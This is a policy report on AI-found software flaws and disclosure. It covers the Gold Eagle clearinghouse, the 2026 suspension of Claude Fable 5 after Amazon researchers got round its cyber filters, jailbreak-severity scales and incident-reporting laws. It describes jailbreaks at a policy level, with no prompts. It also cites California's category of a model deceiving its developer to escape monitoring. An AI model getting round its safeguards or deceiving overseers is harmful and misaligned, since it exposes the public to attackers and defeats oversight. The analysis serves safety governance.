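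Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because, it argues, severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That is a good reason not to wait longer for minor flaws, but it doesn't account for the maintainer's workload. Anthropic's longer deadline for minor flaws lets an overworked volunteer repair the dangerous ones first.

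Vendors made a similar point when Project Zero consulted them. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that they feared a strict deadline would make them fix flaws reported by Google before more severe ones reported by others. They also warned that a sudden change would reveal unpatched flaws to attackers, so Google is phasing the deadlines in.

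In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken no more than 30 days to fix each flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31. Anthropic's dashboard is much less encouraging, but its totals include minor flaws and reports that no outside firm has checked, whereas Project Zero reports only flaws with a demonstrated security impact. Volunteers can apparently meet a 30-day deadline for well-prepared reports of serious flaws, but there is little sign that they could do so for everything a model finds.

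Anthropic itself has struggled to keep to a 90-day disclosure deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November the company gave maintainers 30 more days to deal with serious flaws already past that deadline. There is fairly strong evidence that flaws can't be relied on to stay secret for 90 days. The evidence that a shorter deadline will produce patches sooner is much weaker, since a maintainer with hundreds of reports can't work faster just because all of them are urgent.

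### Favoured access and a short lead

All 11 of Anthropic's launch partners are based in the United States. They were a sensible place to start, because billions of people use their software and benefit when it is repaired, without joining the programme. But members gain an advantage over their competitors, because they can repair their own products first and advertise the result. Under the original confidentiality terms, they also could not freely warn others who used the same component. Anthropic chose the members and also sells them the model. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, which would resolve some of these concerns.

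Cost is another barrier for small organisations. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and got several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. A small company would also need someone to check the results. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists cost, a shortage of AI skills and too little data sharing among the obstacles for defenders. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, but a small hospital with its own ageing systems would not qualify.

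Foreign defenders also face a political barrier. A power grid operator outside the United States can get the least restricted access only if both Anthropic and the US government approve. The programme isn't closed to foreigners, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview. But hospitals and banks in a country on poor terms with the United States could be denied access, even though their patients and customers are no less exposed to attack.

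Defenders' lead over attackers may also be brief. Anthropic said in April that such abilities would soon spread, and five months later OpenAI had a model whose cyber functions needed similar restrictions. Attackers also don't need to wait for an equally strong model. Carlini and colleagues were already finding severe flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, so they advised defenders to start with publicly available models.

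A head start helps only if defenders use it to repair software. Mozilla used it well, but much of the open-source world benefited little. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, warned that other researchers would probably find many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog before Anthropic could report them, and that attackers might find some too.

### Gold Eagle

If a dozen organisations scan the same open-source project, its maintainers may receive a dozen reports of one flaw. The US government tried to reduce this duplication with a clearinghouse. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to create the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, and also involved the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity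 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Participation by companies is voluntary.

The White House launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it. It handles software flaws that people find with AI, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak would still need to use one of the other channels.

According to Mondaq, Gold Eagle checks whether reported flaws are real, merges duplicate reports and passes them to vendors through VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform. A White House official told CNN that engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and help to fix them. Software companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure then receive the checked information. People who find flaws without AI continue to use VINCE directly, and victims of an attack report it elsewhere.

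Merging duplicates could save maintainers a good deal of time, as Anthropic had to remove many from its own reports. But merging doesn't produce patches, and because the White House declined to say which companies were taking part, outsiders can't judge whether Gold Eagle has enough engineers for tens of thousands of findings. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

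Companies also had legal doubts about joining. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Mondaq advised companies unsure whether the law covered their work with Gold Eagle to consult a lawyer and look for protection in the programme's terms.

Trust may be a bigger problem abroad. The NSA gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, and a list of unpatched flaws would help it do that. The executive order doesn't forbid the agency from using a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. Maintainers who dislike this arrangement can instead use Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects. The Linux Foundation launched it on 25 June with around 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).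 Akrites offers projects a single disclosure process, but a maintainer who receives reports from both bodies could still get the duplicates that each was supposed to prevent.

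## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, June and July 2026

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and let only a small number of vetted partners use it. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block cyber requests that could help an attacker. In June 2026 the US government came to believe someone had found a way around those filters, and it responded with export controls, which limit which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. The United States had never before used those powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute.

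### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But CNAS notes that the model card, available at launch, recorded a more limited jailbreak that the British institute had developed within hours.

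Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday evening about a report by its own researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House himself. It was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

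The times below are US Eastern time and come from Anthropic and Axios.

| Date | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the two models | Anthropic and its testers had the detailed test results, and the public had the model card |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls the administration | Amazon and officials knew of the report, but it is unclear whether Anthropic did |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Anthropic's side says it heard of a "national security threat" without details |
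| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The export-control order arrives | The order gave no specifics, but Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the reason |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | The public learned from Anthropic that the dispute concerned a jailbreak |
| By 15 June | Security expert Katie Moussouris publishes a review | One outside expert had read the report, and the public had her summary |
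| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic, Amazon and the government were reviewing the evidence together |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic published a summary of its own tests, while the report stayed private |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | The public still could not read the report |

The order barred all foreign nationals from using both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off the models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Fable 5 had been public for three days and was then unavailable for 18 days.

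A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the end of the controls. Neither confirmation included the government's view of what the jailbreak could do.

### Three accounts of one report

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to point out weaknesses in software when its filters should have stopped it. The three accounts differ on how much that matters.

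| | Anthropic | The administration | Moussouris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the report showed | A narrow bypass that gave no special Mythos-level ability | Access to parts of Mythos that threaten national security | Work that defenders do every day |
| What should have happened | No recall over a narrow jailbreak, and a lawful, transparent process for blocking unsafe models | Anthropic should have fixed the flaw or paused access | No export controls, and no attempt to remove the ability |
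| What the public could examine | A summary of Anthropic's tests | Short statements, and remarks by unnamed officials | Her summary of the report |

The administration's case is the hardest to assess because officials made so little of it public. One source told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the problem as isolated. An official said other companies' models did not pose the same kind of threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. That argument is about what the model could do if someone got past all its filters, while Anthropic's defence is about what Amazon actually got out of it. Both could be right, in which case the remaining question is whether the same method would have worked on more dangerous requests.

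Anthropic's description also became less reassuring over time. On 12 June the company mentioned a small number of minor, known flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that the model had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris describes scripts for testing repairs, which may include the same code. A good test of a repair often has to trigger the original fault, so a script that a defender fairly calls a test could also give an attacker the start of an exploit.

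It is also unclear how many jailbreaks the government had heard about. CNAS writes that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5, but Axios reported only that other companies had called officials. On 12 June, Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak. If the other companies had their own evidence, nobody has published it.

Moussouris founded Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that Anthropic shared the report with her privately and that she appeared to be its only outside reader. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She concluded that nobody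 could remove the ability they found without making the model worse at repairing software.

She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had chosen her, and readers could not compare her summary with the original. Kahn, citing Axios, reports that an unnamed source suggested this choice had angered the White House, which regarded her as a "radical Democrat". That may help explain how the dispute escalated, but it is not evidence against her technical findings.

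Moussouris also objected to using export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added "intrusion software" to its control list. The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks internationally. She was among the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders. The precedent supports her warning about badly drafted rules, but it cannot show whether this model was dangerous.

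Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals called on the government to lift the controls. They argued that many models could already find flaws and write exploits, and that defenders needed the best ones. The signatories could judge that from experience, but Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also called the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted to knowing very little about the specifics. The apparent agreement among outsiders therefore depended heavily on what Anthropic and one reviewer had told them.

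### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. It says that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. In its June statement, Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass.

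If these results are accurate, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this output from attackers. Kimi K2.7 matters most here because Techzine describes it as open source, so nobody can withdraw it. But the company under suspicion ran the comparison, and its summary omits the number of attempts and the exact conditions. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's test code, and weaker models that match a stronger one on easy tasks can still fall far behind on hard ones.

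Anthropic responds that its filters have a "safety margin". They deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure doesn't expose anything dangerous. If the library chatbot worked this way, it would refuse all questions about a novel's last chapter, even how many pages it has. A reader who tricked it into giving the page count would have bypassed the filter without learning the ending. Anthropic says that Amazon's method likewise bypassed its filters without exposing anything dangerous. An outsider would need the report, and tests on harder requests, to confirm that claim.

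Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter stops variations on the technique. The new filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that this left defenders with a weaker model for routine work, and that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5. She had been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but she was right that blocking it would hinder defenders.

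Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The phrase is Anthropic's description of CAISI's opinion, and Anthropic does not give the test results. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, which Anthropic does not claim in its post. Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

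CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department's order is harder to understand if CAISI thought the old safeguards were so strong. Perhaps CAISI reached this view only after 12 June, or perhaps officials thought even strong safeguards were insufficient for a model like Mythos. The public record does not show whether either explanation is correct.

A later outside test gives some support for the safeguards. The July announcement *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak. The test came after the repair, and Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak, so the result can't show who was right in June.

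### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Project Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The scale resembles CVSS, which scores the severity of software flaws, but it grades techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.

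A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes. Two measure what an attacker gains, and two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause serious harm.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The model gives expert-level help, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
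| Ease of weaponization | An attacker who knows the technique still needs great skill and many tries | It works almost at once, with little skill |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill in cyber attacks, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could greatly help an expert hacker but require so much careful prompting that few hackers could use it.

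The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were three times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples ranging from a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) to a textbook demonstration found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

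The calculated level is provisional and serves as a floor. The grader may raise it but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- A particular output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other unrepaired findings.

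The floor stops a developer from calculating an awkward result and then explaining it away, but it protects less against a developer that chooses low scores on the axes from the start.

Capability gain has a special role. If it is zero, the grader stops there and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, a component that countless programs use to keep records of their activity. Imagine that someone jailbreaks a model and it identifies this flaw:

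1. In December 2021, Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The attacker gains something he couldn't get elsewhere, so capability gain is high.
2. The grader therefore goes on to the other three axes, and their scores can push the level up further.
3. Today, every scanner detects the same flaw. A jailbroken model could give exactly the same answer, but capability gain is now zero, so the grader stops and records CJS-0.

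The model behaves the same way in both years, and only the baseline has changed. Comparing against that baseline makes sense for measuring what one answer adds to an attacker's abilities. It is less useful for judging the safeguard, because a technique that gets a model to find an old flaw might also get it to find an unknown one.

Careful researchers are especially likely to get a low score from a grader who looks only at their output, because they may deliberately use known or planted flaws to avoid creating anything dangerous. On Anthropic's comparison, Amazon's finding would probably score zero. Anthropic defines capability gain by what the technique unblocks, so a grader could privately try the technique on harder tasks before deciding, and should do so whenever the original test was deliberately harmless.

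### A standing government process

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It too would judge jailbreaks on four axes:

- **Universality** is how many kinds of dangerous request the technique works on.
- **Depth** is whether it works for one exchange, for a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task on its own.
- **Unlocks** is how dangerous the resulting information or behaviour is, compared with what people can already get.
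- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Universality and unlocks correspond closely to Anthropic's breadth and capability gain. Diffusion overlaps with discoverability but also distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a ready-made prompt. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth, which is a gap because a jailbreak that lasts for one answer is less useful for a long attack than one that lasts through hours of independent work.

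A related objection from Resilient Cyber is that Anthropic's scale would give a jailbreak the same score in a customer-service chatbot as in a model that can operate a company's servers, where it matters far more. Neither set of axes fully solves this, so each organisation would still have to consider what its own copy of the model can access.

CNAS focuses more on procedure than on scores. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for handling new jailbreaks. They would receive each report, reproduce the attack and variations of it, and try it on other companies' models. They would then assess its severity, tell the rest of the government, and authorise any public disclosure.

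The government would match its response to the result. It could seek a fix for one jailbreak, broader changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users, or an end to public access. It could also help likely victims strengthen their defences, which may be the only useful response if attackers have already copied the technique.

With such a process, officials could have made something like Anthropic's comparison before issuing the order. But CNAS does not say how fast the agencies should work, or whether a model should stay online while they do. In June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes, but the joint review took more than two weeks. A rule for the first few hours of an emergency would matter as much as the final score.

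### Who grades, and against what?

Both schemes depend on trusting someone to grade the jailbreak. Anthropic proposed using its scale to decide how to respond to findings about its own models. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares this to letting software vendors maintain their own scoring system, and would prefer a broader body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP already has a draft scale for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer discloses that he helped found that project, so he, like Anthropic, has an interest in which scale is used.

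CNAS's graders, CAISI and the NSA, also have conflicts of interest. CAISI is part of the department that ordered the suspension. The NSA could have uses for a jailbreak it is supposed to help repair, just as it could for the unpatched flaws reported to Gold Eagle. Giving the two agencies' evidence to an outside panel would help, especially when a developer disputes the result.

The choice of baseline can determine a jailbreak's severity score before anyone examines the jailbreak. Anthropic compares the help a jailbreak gives with the help available from common tools, including weaker AI models, but developers may later withdraw some of those models or improve their safeguards. The baseline also includes a developer's own products, so if Anthropic released another model with weaker filters, jailbreaks of Fable 5 that gave the same help would receive lower severity scores.

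Total risk can also grow unnoticed when the baseline moves, which is the problem Wallace and colleagues saw in relying on marginal risk alone. A published score should therefore at least include the date and the tools used for comparison.

Anthropic's draft gives a technique zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but the maximum score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public. Amazon's finding seems to meet both conditions, because the report was private but Moussouris considered the requests in it ordinary. The second rule should apply, because other people could think of the same technique even if one researcher keeps it secret.

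Giving a jailbreak a lower severity score because its finder kept it secret could also discourage repairs. A developer might put off fixing it, and a frustrated finder could raise the score just by threatening to publish. It would be fairer to estimate how long a capable attacker would need to discover the technique independently. A grader could read the full report in confidence to make that estimate, then publish the four scores, the baseline and a short explanation. Readers could then dispute the reasoning without seeing the method, which they could not do in June.

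### The draft after July

Anthropic's page still describes the CJS scale as an early draft. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the framework aims to give developers a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft and suggests, without confirmation, that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, might have helped write it.

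The Forum also uses four measures: capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It scores each from 0 to 3, groups the first two as severity and the last two as likelihood, and combines them into a rating from low to critical. As before, capability gain limits the rating, and the baseline moves as other tools improve. The Forum adds that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but ordinary security practices should deal with it.

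The new version seems to handle secret reports better. According to Tom's Hardware, a technique scores zero for ease of discovery when finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or unusual equipment. Secrecy is not one of these criteria, so an easy jailbreak would no longer score low just because its finder had kept quiet.

Developers still control the framework. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework until it has considered them. The framework covers only cyber attacks, not the weapons-related jailbreaks that OpenAI and Anthropic were grading by unpublished standards in August.

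## What developers must tell governments, 2021 to 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's framework gives developers a way to rate a jailbreak, but it doesn't require them to report one to a government. A few laws do require companies to report dangerous flaws or events. China has required reports of software flaws since 2021, and the European Union (EU) began requiring reports of some flaws in September 2026. Newer laws in the EU, California and New York cover AI models, but they mostly apply to incidents that have already caused serious harm.

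### When an AI incident becomes reportable

California's law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first such law in the United States. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

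The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a weapon or a cyberattack.
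- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

In California, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before it causes harm. If a researcher shows a developer a universal jailbreak for weapons-related requests and nobody has misused it, the developer can fix the model without reporting an incident to the state.

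SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This tests marginal risk against a stricter baseline than the one in Anthropic's severity scale, which also includes what weaker AI models can do. Under the California law, a developer can't exclude the risk from a dangerous answer by arguing that a rival's chatbot would have given it too.

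The incident report can be brief. It gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can describe what happened in conceptual terms and doesn't have to send prompts or code.

The public gets different documents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk and, when they release a model, a summary of their risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as that is safe. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator may later be able to find out what was removed.

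Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish an annual report with anonymised totals, which won't tell customers which company's model was involved. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and only officials who need that information may see it.

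Under SB 53, a developer can't use a contract to stop staff who handle critical safety risks from warning the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. This protection doesn't cover outside researchers who have signed a bug bounty's secrecy agreement, although they may know just as much about the danger. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but an unused jailbreak usually won't qualify as one.

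### New York and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law but requires developers to report incidents faster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*) and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (*Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia entry).

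The difference between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline may be smaller than it looks. The New York Law Journal (2025) quotes the governor's office as saying that the 72 hours run from "determining that an incident occurred". A short deadline has limited value if the developer can take its time making that determination. If a developer found worrying records on 1 March and concluded on 20 March that they showed a reportable incident, New York's deadline would be 23 March. California's would be 16 March if "discovering" the incident meant finding the records, but 4 April if it meant reaching the conclusion.

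Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive reports and oversee developers. California's SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own reporting duty, but has no such provision for another state's law. Each additional state law, such as Illinois's SB 315, could therefore add another form and deadline. GAO reports that several experts it consulted named fragmented regulation as a problem for cyber defenders.

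The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

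These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with the European Commission's power to enforce them starting a year later. Under the code, developers also send the AI Office a full account of a model's risks by the time they release the model. The public may get a summary, from which the developer can remove commercially sensitive material or details that would weaken its safeguards if published. Unlike California, the EU can require a report of a serious security breach even if nobody was hurt.

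### Reporting software flaws to the state

China's rule on software vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. A vendor that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The report includes the affected versions and the flaw's technical characteristics. The rule encourages outside researchers to report flaws to the ministry but does not require it.

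The rule also generally bars researchers from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a patch. They can't release tools made for exploiting the flaw, or give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the vendor. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in a component used by a dozen foreign companies may therefore be unable to warn them all.

In November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the software. Telling the maintainer first is normal in coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

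The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower reporting duty. It covers flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, along with severe security incidents affecting a product. *Policy Pulse* gives its start date as 11 September 2026 and its deadlines as 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. For an exploited flaw, a manufacturer would report as follows:

1. On 1 October at noon, it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its home router. By noon on 2 October, it sends an early warning that can be very short.
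2. By noon on 4 October, it adds general information about the product, the flaw and the attack, and says what users can do.
3. It releases a patch on 20 October. By 3 November, 14 days later, it sends a final report with a fuller description and details of the repair.

The reports go through a shared platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The law applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU, so it may cover an AI program that customers install, but generally not a chatbot that people only use through a website.

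| Rule | What a company must report | To whom, and how fast | What the public gets | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, including some cybersecurity breaches | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Summaries, without sensitive details | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Safety documents with explained redactions, and annual totals from 2027 | In force |
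| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The same safety documents as in California, and annual state reports | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | National response team and ENISA, in steps from 24 hours | No automatic publication of reports | Reporting duty in force |
| China's 2021 rule | Any flaw in the vendor's own product | Industry ministry, within two days | Usually no details before a patch | In force |

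### A government store of unpatched flaws

Both software laws give officials information about flaws that users can't yet fix. Critics object that spies or criminals could steal this information, and that the government could use it to attack others.

In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A month later, attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Although the NSA had kept its collection of flaws deliberately and the EU collects reports to get flaws repaired, a thief could use either collection.

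Microsoft suggested in 2022 that China's reporting rule had probably contributed to greater use of unpatched flaws by Chinese state hackers. Microsoft inferred this from the timing and pattern of attacks, since outsiders can't trace a particular report through the ministry to a hacker. The rule does give the state early knowledge of flaws in products that foreigners also use. The NSA's part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse raises a similar concern.

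In October 2023, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against a draft EU rule requiring manufacturers to report flaws. They warned that many government bodies would have access to a constantly updated list of unpatched flaws. They wanted manufacturers to report flaws only after a fix or workaround was available, and a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

The final law kept the 24-hour warning but has several safeguards:

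- Manufacturers need to report only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.
- The early warning can leave out how the flaw works.
- The national team that receives a report can delay sending it to other countries for security reasons. In exceptional cases, ENISA may receive only general information at first.
- ENISA must protect the shared platform.

The EU's rule covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and this narrow trigger probably does the most to limit the harm from a leak. Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of flaws, so the EU collects far fewer of them than a rule like China's does. At least one group of attackers also already knows every flaw reported under the EU's rule. A leak could still do harm, since Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks can spread much further once a flaw is public.

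A store of weapons-related jailbreaks would need even more care, because some attacks may keep working on open-weight models for years. California asks for only a short statement about an incident, so a thief would learn less from its files than from a ministry's full technical reports.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

A government can also examine a model directly instead of waiting for its developer to describe a problem. Section 3 of the US executive order that created Gold Eagle, printed in full in the Federal Register, provides for this by telling federal agencies to set up two things.

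The agencies must develop classified benchmarks to measure what AI models can do in cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

They must also design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

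The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be long before the public release. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to electricity companies on 31 October, the government could start testing it on 1 October, even if the public release was planned for the following year. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. Mondaq describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials who worried about national security and those who opposed regulation.

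Section 3 does not authorise the government to require a licence or approval before release, but the government has other powers. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and ten days later his administration used export controls against Claude Fable 5. A developer may therefore have good reason to volunteer a model for testing.

Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the benchmarks is meant to keep adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. She objects that independent researchers can't know where the threshold lies or whether the government applies it consistently. Even some of the developers' own staff may not be allowed to know, because they lack security clearance.

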